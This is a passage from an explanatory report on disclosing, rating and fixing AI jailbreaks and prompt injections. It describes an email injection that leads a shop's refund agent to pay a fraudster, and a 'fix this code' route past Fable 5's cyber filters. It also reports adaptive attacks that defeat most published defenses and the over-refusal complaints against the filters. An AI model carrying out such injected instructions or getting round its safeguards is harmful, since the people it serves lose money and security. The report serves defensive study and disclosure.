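However, Anthropic shared the report with at least one outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and said that Anthropic was not paying her. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Fable 5 had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it. She judged this to be "the model working as intended" for defense. Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the behaviour. Sharing the evidence may not settle what a result means, but it ensures that people can discuss the same result.

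The details can quickly get lost. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That could describe either Pliny's claim or Amazon's, though the evidence for the two was very different.

### A checklist for an honest showcase

Presenters can avoid most of these problems by giving the audience a few facts:

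- **Version and settings.** Name the product, model version and date, and list the filters and permissions that were active. If safety reasons prevent naming the model, say at least whether its weights are downloadable and whether anyone has removed its refusals.
- **Failed tries.** Give the number of attempts behind the successful one, including those made while preparing. Run the final attack again and report how often it works. This matters most for a recording, because the presenter can choose the best run.
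- **Comparison.** Try to get the same result with a search engine and a weaker model, and have someone who knows the subject compare the answers. For an agent that takes actions, compare it with the process it replaces.
- **Vendor notice.** State when the vendor learned of the fault and what it changed. If the vendor disputes the finding, include its reply.
- **Redaction.** Remove working attack text, dangerous instructions and personal data from the public version. Give the complete record to the vendor and to an independent expert who can confirm what the audience can't see.
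- **Interests.** Tell the audience if the presenter sells a remedy for the problem.

The shop's engineers could cover most of this in half a minute. They might tell the directors that they attacked a simulated copy with both filters and the 50-euro cap turned on, and that two of 200 attempts sent money to the wrong account. The email shown on the screen worked in five of 20 reruns. A clerk who received the same email would have phoned the customer first. The engineers sent the full record to the model's vendor a month ago and have had no reply.

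With those facts, the directors can discuss whether to require a phone call or restrict refunds to the original card, when they would otherwise probably spend the meeting arguing about whether the demonstration was a fluke.

### Theatre and the single working exploit

Security conferences have an incentive to entertain. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) calls Black Hat, DEF CON and a smaller event in the same week "infotainment at its finest", and complains that there is far too much of it. DEF CON alone had 874 sessions in 2025, so a speaker with a frightening demonstration has an advantage over one with a careful table of results. Semgrep is a security vendor, and its blog competes for the same attention.

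Presenters' financial interests add to the suspicion. Zenity (2026) announced $125 million in new funding the same week as its browser talk. Its account of the conference covers both the attacks and the funding, and ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. The company's co-founder Michael Bargury may well be right that the problem is "not a bug we can patch away", but he also has a commercial interest in people believing him. Trend Micro likewise recommends its own products in its report on Pwn2Own.

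Security specialists usually reply that a single working exploit is enough to matter, because an attacker needs only one way in and others can copy it once it is found. The Codex flaws support this reply. OpenAI did not need to know what share of malicious folders would work before fixing the fault, and its customers are better off whatever the contestants' motives were.

The reply is strongest when the demonstration ends with the harm itself, such as code running on a victim's computer or a stranger gaining access to a Google Drive. It is weaker when the demonstration produces text, because a weapon recipe adds to the danger only if it is accurate, hard to find elsewhere and useful to someone who would act on it. For something as deadly as anthrax, one accurate recipe could still be too many, so having experts check the answer in private matters more than calculating an exact success rate.

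The reply does not apply to the House session's abliterated models, because the presenters had no safeguard to defeat. Their demonstration supports a different claim, that people can easily obtain models that don't refuse. To act on that claim, a lawmaker needs to know how capable those models are and what help they give beyond a search engine, and a frightening answer can't establish either.

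## Reporting findings and rating their severity

The shop's engineers sent the model's vendor a full record of their attack a month ago and have had no reply. The vendor may be slow, the record may lack something its staff need, or it may have gone to an inbox that nobody reads. Anyone who finds a fault in an AI system must decide what to send, who should get it, when to publish and how serious the fault is. The conventions for these decisions are much less settled for AI than for ordinary software.

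### What a usable report contains

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard form that covers the system, the time, the fault, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If the fault lies in a model's output, they also want to know how often the bad output appears, since a single bad reply may be a fluke. The recipient also needs to know whom the fault affects and what harm is likely, so that it can decide which reports to handle first.

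A short report of a harmless fault in the shop's support agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The agent answers Polish emails in English if they contain an English product name |
| System | Agent settings of 3 November, both filters on, the model's exact version number, reached by email from Poland |
| Time and records | 4 November, 10:15 to 11:40, conversations 881 to 920 |
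| Expected behaviour | The shop's instructions tell the agent to reply in the customer's language |
| Steps to reproduce | Ask in Polish when an order will arrive, using the English name of the product. Repeat in a new conversation with the Polish name |
| How often it happens | 13 of 20 emails with the English name, 1 of 20 with the Polish name |
| Who it affects | Customers who write in Polish, about 60 a month |
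| Likely harm | Some customers have to write again. The fault puts no money or personal data at risk |
| Other systems | Not tested, but other shops that rent the same model may have the same fault |
| Publication | Not public, and the reporter has no plans to publish |

The comparison between the two product names shows the engineers where to look. Twenty tries give only a rough rate (the true figure could be between about 43% and 82%), but that is precise enough for a fault like this. Staff can use the conversation numbers to find the logs without guessing which emails the reporter means.

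The last row matters more when a fault is dangerous. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has published a finding or is about to, because it affects how quickly they must act. Of the 12 reporting systems the researchers examined, only those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) included this question.

### Why AI strains coordinated disclosure

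In ordinary software, people who find a vulnerability usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately, give the vendor a few months to fix it, and then publish. The delay protects users who are still exposed, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. If a vulnerability affects several companies, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all, arrange a common disclosure date and publish an advisory, as it has done since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave value this arrangement because no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

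The arrangement works less well for AI because one attack may succeed against many companies' models, as in the agent contests. If the finder publishes after the first vendor fixes its model, every vendor that never heard about the attack is exposed. The finder may not know who all those vendors are, because companies often build a model into a product without telling the public. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in their forms could take a day or more.

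A model's outputs vary, so a jailbreak may work three times in ten, whereas an exploit for ordinary software typically either works or fails on a given version. Most commercial models also run on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor can change them without showing users a new version number. If an attack stops working, the finder can't easily tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw, an unrelated update broke the attack, or it failed by chance.

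Some findings remain dangerous after the vendor has fixed its product. For example, a jailbreak published for one model may still work on copies of open models that people have already downloaded. In some cases the evidence itself is illegal. Someone who finds that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may break the law by keeping the image or sending it to the vendor. Only one of the 12 systems in the audit by Longpre and colleagues gave people who report flaws guidance on this.

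### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for somewhere to report faults at 264 companies, which they took from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites and the main bounty platforms, found 168 policies, and sorted the vendors into three groups:

| Group | Share of vendors | Approach |
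|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 16% | They specify which AI faults they accept, or offer a separate place to send them |
| Silent | 44% | They take security reports, but their policies don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 39% | They turn AI reports away or have no reporting channel |

The last group is probably less hostile than "restrictive" suggests. The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors. If all 96 are among the 103 restrictive ones, only seven vendors had a policy that turned AI reports away, and the others had never set up a channel.

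Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because many of those platforms are harder for an outsider to attack than a public chatbot.

Vendors that did mention AI were more likely to accept reports of faults that resemble ordinary security problems. In their policies, they accepted unauthorised access to data in all nine cases where it came up and prompt injection in 10 of 14, but jailbreaks in only three of 11 and false statements by a model in one of seven. Yet most of the incidents in the study concerned unsafe content. The incidents came from a public database that relies on journalists, users and researchers, so it probably misses unpublicised data leaks. Even so, in the summer of 2025, someone harmed by what a chatbot wrote would often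 have had no official place to report it. A few large developers have since added reporting channels, such as OpenAI's safety bounty.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is meant to replace many separate reporting forms with one. Longpre and colleagues designed it after auditing 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. The forms ranged in length from seven fields for OpenAI's software bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems. Three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to publication, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when competitors' models could have the same flaw.

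The FLARE-AI form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. The other two answers determine which questions appear next.

The form requires only six fields: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. Reporters can add more detail, up to about 30 fields in total. The developers consulted 49 experts, and this design is a compromise between those who file reports, who wanted a short form, and those who receive them, who wanted detail. Steps to reproduce the flaw are optional, so a valid report can leave an engineer with nothing to test.

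The tool then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the system and the flaw. The reporter chooses who gets the file. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it doesn't build up a large collection of reports on unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

One option is to report a flaw to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre receives reports through VINCE, the platform it already uses for software vulnerabilities. Its specialists and the university's AI security incident team review each report and, if it merits action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and publish a note about it so that companies they did not contact can check their own products.

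At launch, however, FLARE-AI was only a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the tool produced a list of recipients and a file to download, so reporters presumably still had to send the file themselves. Security researchers tested early versions on flaws they had found in real systems, which helped the developers remove confusing terms. It is still unknown whether the tool leads to more reports or faster responses.

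Even a finished version would only deliver reports, and each company would still decide whether to act on them. Easy distribution also makes the most dangerous jailbreaks easier to leak. If a researcher sends a working biological jailbreak to a dozen organisations, any of them could leak it. It would be safer to send the full text only to developers whose models it affects and a general description to everyone else.

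### Missing channels, silence and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even experienced researchers have trouble reporting universal jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about one, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. They also tried the feedback options in Google's product. A thumbs-down button let them label a reply as unsafe, but they couldn't describe the method that produced it, and Google didn't confirm receiving their feedback.

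The confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties are broad. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved" ones, without the company's consent. OpenAI's cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these restrictions never expire, whereas a traditional disclosure agreement lasts a few months. It is also unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. A researcher who refuses to sign has to keep quiet or post the jailbreak publicly, where criminals may see it before the developer can respond.

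Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the reports themselves, often by rules that researchers can't see. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has an incentive to call a successful jailbreak minor. They suspect that fear of lawsuits strengthens that incentive, because a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, but they give no example of a company that ignored a report for fear of being sued.

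Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But their complaint about confidentiality is based on the terms' current wording, and that wording is hard to defend because a ban on discussing a jailbreak that no longer works does little to protect the public.

Anthropic's own channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 suggests that looser terms are practical. It pays nothing, but researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors and publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this channel more open because of outside pressure. It may also be more open because details of a biological jailbreak could remain dangerous for longer than details of a cyber jailbreak.

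Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and publish how long each company takes to fix its model.

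### The developers' reasons

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong place for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It adds, in policy text quoted by Piao and colleagues, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Other companies give similar reasons. Meta cites results that can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI cites problems it can't fix directly.

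The point about the user's own session is reasonable when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing at them, but not when they obtain weapon instructions, which could harm other people. Inconsistent results are a smaller obstacle than Meta's wording suggests, since a company can set a threshold, as the shop did by requiring two successes in 20 runs.

Google's argument about fixes is partly right, because blocking one jailbreak usually leaves others open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Developers can also learn from reports they can't fully act on, for instance that attackers now need ten minutes instead of seven hours.

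Developers have a better case for delaying publication than for refusing reports. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can use it that day, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. The danger justifies keeping the attack text secret, perhaps permanently if the attack also works on models that people have downloaded, but it doesn't justify concealing that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to respond.

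### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

A shared scale would make it easier to settle disagreements over severity ratings. In July 2026, after the government order that had suspended Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The framework is inspired by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

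The CJS levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds experts up |
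| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

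The scale is exponential, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Averaging the levels would then be misleading. A model with two CJS-2 jailbreaks has the same average level as one with a CJS-4 and a CJS-0, but the second model's jailbreaks would be more than 12 times as serious in total.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise if, for example, the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes worse in combination with another finding, or reveals a critical new vulnerability in widely used software. Without this option, a narrow, difficult and secret jailbreak would get a low rating however damaging its one result was.

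The ban on lowering a level, which seems meant to stop companies from playing down their problems, is a weak safeguard if the same company also assigns the four scores.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the framework with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 that let attackers run their own code on servers using a common piece of logging software.

Suppose a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would be high. The breadth score would be zero if the technique found only this vulnerability, and higher if it also found others. Either way, assessors could raise the jailbreak's severity rating to critical, because Log4Shell was a severe new vulnerability in very widely used software.

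Now suppose the same technique gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell. The model's output is the same as before, but every scanner already detects this vulnerability, so the capability gain for attackers is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works the first time.

### Is this the right baseline?

It seems right to base the urgency of a response on how much a finding adds to what attackers already have. Amazon's examples of Fable 5 finding and exploiting vulnerabilities looked alarming until Anthropic reproduced them with weaker models. A severity scale based only on the output would have missed that weaker models could do the same. Such a scale would also encourage developers to block common security work, which defenders need at least as much as attackers do.

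The same baseline is a poor test of whether safeguards work. If a filter should have blocked a request and didn't, it failed, even if a free scanner could have given the same answer. A technique that finds Log4Shell might also find an unknown vulnerability, so assessors should try it on harder problems that existing tools can't solve before recording a zero.

The baseline also depends on what other companies release. If existing tools include rival AI models, a weakness that they all share could get a low score at every company, because an attacker blocked by one model can use another. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from Mozilla's AI bounty platform, severity instead rises with the number of models and vendors affected. The first method suits a single developer, which may be right that fixing its own model would achieve little, but CERT/CC needs to know how many developers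 are affected because it could ask them all to fix their models.

Existing tools are also more useful to some attackers than to others. The framework gives its top score for capability gain only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level results or speed experts up. A jailbreak that gets a model to guide a novice through an attack every professional knows could score low, although novices far outnumber professionals. The score for ease of weaponisation may capture some of this danger, but only if capability gain scores above zero. Choosing between zero and one for capability gain can therefore matter more than any other judgment an assessor makes.

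Another problem, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, is that the four criteria leave out what the jailbroken model can do in a particular product. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar gap, because a base score doesn't show whether attackers are using a vulnerability or can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced federal repair rules based on CVSS with a decision method that considers more of the context.

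A CJS level would be of little help to the shop, since Anthropic treats fraud separately from cyber misuse. The shop would do better to estimate its losses in euros. If fraudsters sent 300 hostile emails a month, 1% of them worked and each success cost 40 euros, the shop would lose 120 euros a month. It should rate leaks of customers' addresses separately, because a leak might cost the shop nothing and still put a customer in danger.

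Resilient Cyber also doubts that AI companies should maintain the scale used to judge their own models. It would prefer OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). If the members adopt it, researchers could compare different companies' grades, but they would still need someone independent to check them.

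## Fixing what was found and testing the fix

The shop's testers found two faults in the refund agent. In 200 attempts to trigger each fault, they got 20 refunds that the policy forbids and two that went to the wrong bank account. The shop now has to decide which fault to fix first, find its cause, choose a fix, and check that it works.

### From a report to a cause

Sorting reports by urgency is called triage. The shop starts with the misdirected refunds, even though forbidden refunds are ten times as common in the tests. A forbidden refund goes to a customer the shop can identify and ask for the money back, but a misdirected refund goes to a stranger, and an honest customer may lose the money. The shop temporarily blocks customers from naming a new bank account, which gives the engineers time to find a better fix.

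The engineers then replay the fake courier notice in the simulated copy, changing one thing at a time. The original email worked in five of 20 reruns. If the email never works without the hidden line, that line is probably part of the cause. If removing the courier's logo cuts the successes from five to three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

They also read the log of each step. The incoming filter let the email through, the model requested a refund to the fraudster's account, and the refund function paid without checking who had chosen the account. Fixing any of the three could have prevented the payment.

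Some of the forbidden refunds have a simpler cause. Testers split one large refund into two smaller ones, and the software applied its 50-euro cap to each separately. The engineers can fix this with a few lines of code that add up the refunds on an order. Retraining the model to notice split refunds would take much longer and work less reliably.

### What each fix stops and costs

| Fix | What it can stop | What it costs or leaves open |
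|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Mistakes caused by a missing or unclear rule, and some crude attacks | Cheap to write, but hostile text can persuade the model to ignore them |
| Filter | Attacks that resemble known ones | Processing time and blocked customers, and a disguised attack may get through |
| Further training | Attacks similar to those in the training data | Only the vendor can retrain the shop's rented model, which may then refuse more valid requests |
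| Narrower permissions | A harmful action, even after an attack has misled the model | The agent can do less, so staff handle the exceptions |
| Separation of untrusted content | Hidden instructions reaching the part of the system that can act | A redesign, and false information can still get through |

To prevent misdirected refunds, the shop could permanently send refunds only to the original card. The fraudster might still trick the agent into issuing a refund, but couldn't collect it. Customers whose cards have expired would have to phone. If 15 customers phoned each month and each call took ten minutes, staff would spend two and a half hours a month on these calls.

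Separation would take more work. One model, with no access to tools, would read the forwarded email and fill in a form with an order number and a yes or no for damage. Software would reject any other content. A second model, which can issue refunds, would receive the form but never the email. The fraudster could still lie about the damage but couldn't pass along a bank account, because the form has no field for one.

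### Attackers who adapt to the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defenses' creators had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the paper reported rates above 90% against most of them.

The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs not adjusted to the defense. The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense. In one method, a program proposed attacks, scored them, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. Another method also trained the attacking model on its scores. More than 500 people took part in a separate online contest.

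| Defense | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate filter | 71% |
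| MELON | Run the agent again with a harmless request and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a fix will stop an attacker who is trying to get around it.

The adaptive rates probably overstate what the shop's fraudster could do. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search program could see each filter's confidence scores. The fraudster sees nothing after sending an email, though they might buy the same filter and practise on it. The researchers still consider filters useful as one layer of defense because they block unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defenses narrows an agent's permissions, so the results aren't evidence against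 the original-card rule.

The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The paper recommends telling human testers how a defense works before they attack it. For the shop, this means giving testers the details of the new filter, because rerunning the old emails would not show whether someone could get round it.

Later evidence is mixed. Participants in the 2026 agent contest broke all 13 models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B. Dziemian and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks and human red-teamers continued to bypass proposed defenses.

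Training a model to resist attacks works better when the attacks keep changing. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that earlier work on image-recognition models found meaningful robustness only when training kept generating new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies a similar idea to language models by training the attacker alongside the defenders.

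The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest the same limit. Successful injections fell 18-fold in OpenAI's own test, but with attacks from Gray Swan's Arena, the chance of a success within 15 tries fell only about threefold. Astra is also a newer model, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 comes closer to testing a single fix. Stronger safeguards cut the success rate of its best automated jailbreak from 10% to zero, but UK AISI kept finding other jailbreaks.

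### How many clean retests are enough

Suppose the shop wants to restore customers' ability to name a new bank account and has added a filter for hidden instructions. The engineers rerun the courier email 20 times, and the attack fails every time. How strong is this evidence that the filter works?

If the attack still works with probability p on each run, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

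(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation works well once n is large:

| Runs without a success | 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The email failed in all 20 reruns, which is good evidence that the filter has helped. It used to work about 25% of the time, and if it still did, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be only 0.3%. But 20 reruns would be a poor test for an attack that used to work 10% of the time, because it would have a 12% chance of failing every time even if the shop had changed nothing.

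The shop needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. If fraudsters sent 300 such emails a month, a rate of 1% would still mean three misdirected refunds of 40 euros each, or 120 euros a month.

One success in 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. A test that allows for one success needs about 470 runs to show a rate below 1%. The shop should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good would make the limit misleading. If the engineers change the filter after a success, they have to restart the count.

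The limit applies only to the attacks the shop retries. Testing one email 300 times shows little about how the system would handle a Polish version or an instruction hidden in an image. The shop could test 30 variations ten times each, but the 300 results would not be fully independent, because variations on one method tend to succeed or fail together. Even 3,000 clean runs wouldn't show how likely someone is to invent a new method.

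The shop also needs to test the filter on honest messages. If the filter lets through all 300 of a set of independently chosen real courier notices and valid refund requests, the shop can use the same formula to estimate that it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of such messages.

The original-card rule is ordinary code that returns the same result for the same input. The engineers can therefore read it and test a handful of cases, such as a new account, a missing account number and an expired card, instead of running it 300 times.

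### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair a safeguard while its newest models were switched off. It had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

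According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch and found no universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the filters. They used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted, according to a post by Katie Moussouris quoted by Willison (2026). Fable refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts that tested them.

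*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses. In one case, Fable also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, according to people familiar with them. Security teams use such demonstrations to understand and fix flaws.

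Amazon shared its report with officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 the next afternoon. The order required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. This included foreign nationals inside the US and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

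Anthropic then trained a new filter to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that, in a very small fraction, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure would be more useful if Anthropic had also published the number of attempts and the old filter's rate. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The figure also covers only the specific technique in the report.

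The new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic doesn't give a rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even with the earlier filters, independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and fell back to Opus 4.8 on others. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

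### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order is that Fable's filters kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an administration official as saying that other models on the market had not reached that level. If Amazon could get past the filters for one task, a foreign intelligence service might do so for a more dangerous one. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

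Officials also said they had tried a milder remedy. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Another source told Nolan that Anthropic had been given 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Both sides' accounts could be partly true if Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable immediately but was willing to keep working on the filter.

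The main argument against the order is that Amazon's technique gave attackers little they didn't already have. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. According to Kahn, about 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". On this view, the order took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could still use other models.

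The order was also very broad. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic disables new models after government calls them a national security concern*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that targeted access controls could be legitimate but called the across-the-board restriction "highly questionable". Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because no company can prevent every jailbreak.

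Some objections were procedural. The letter gave no details of the jailbreak, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Export control experts told Reuters that companies usually offer AI models through remote access, which export regulations do not control, so the department's legal authority was uncertain.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. A finding in that evaluation more dangerous than Amazon's examples would strengthen the case for the order, but Kessler described none.

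Based on the published evidence, the order seems out of proportion to what Amazon found. The government could have had CAISI repeat Amazon's tasks on weaker models before cutting off every foreign user. Acting so quickly would be easier to defend if someone was already exploiting the technique. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of doing so, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. However, most of the reassuring evidence came from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in restoring access to its models.

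It is also doubtful how much the new filter improved security. According to Kahn, Moussouris wrote that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defense. Anthropic itself lists repairing simple or already known vulnerabilities as a benign use that its filters should allow. But a programmer who wants to fix a vulnerability may send almost the same request as an attacker who wants to find it. After Fable returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

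Biology filters can also block legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that scientists studying a treatment sometimes need to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. But Anthropic judges that Fable could give a malicious user biological capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. This makes wrongful refusals easier to justify in biology than in the Amazon case, where less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

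### Keeping old attacks as tests

After fixing a fault, the shop should keep the attack as a regression test, which engineers repeat after later changes to see whether the fault has returned. It could return if the vendor updates the model, or if an employee shortens the instructions and deletes a sentence that had prevented it. For each test, the shop saves the email, the settings and the log entry that would count as a failure. It runs the tests, along with a set of valid refund requests, before each change goes live.

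Outsiders can do this across several models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform, found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable tests short, so 11 is a minimum, and the fall from 91 may partly reflect unfinished testing.

Contests can supply much larger collections of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues built a set of 2,679 by selecting up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, a limit that kept the easiest combinations from dominating the set. The organisers shared attacks with the developers and with UK AISI and CAISI. They also published the testing software and offered to run the full set for others on request.

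A developer can use these attacks to train a model, find a weakness or test a fix. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its security tests and to advise on how to design future contests.

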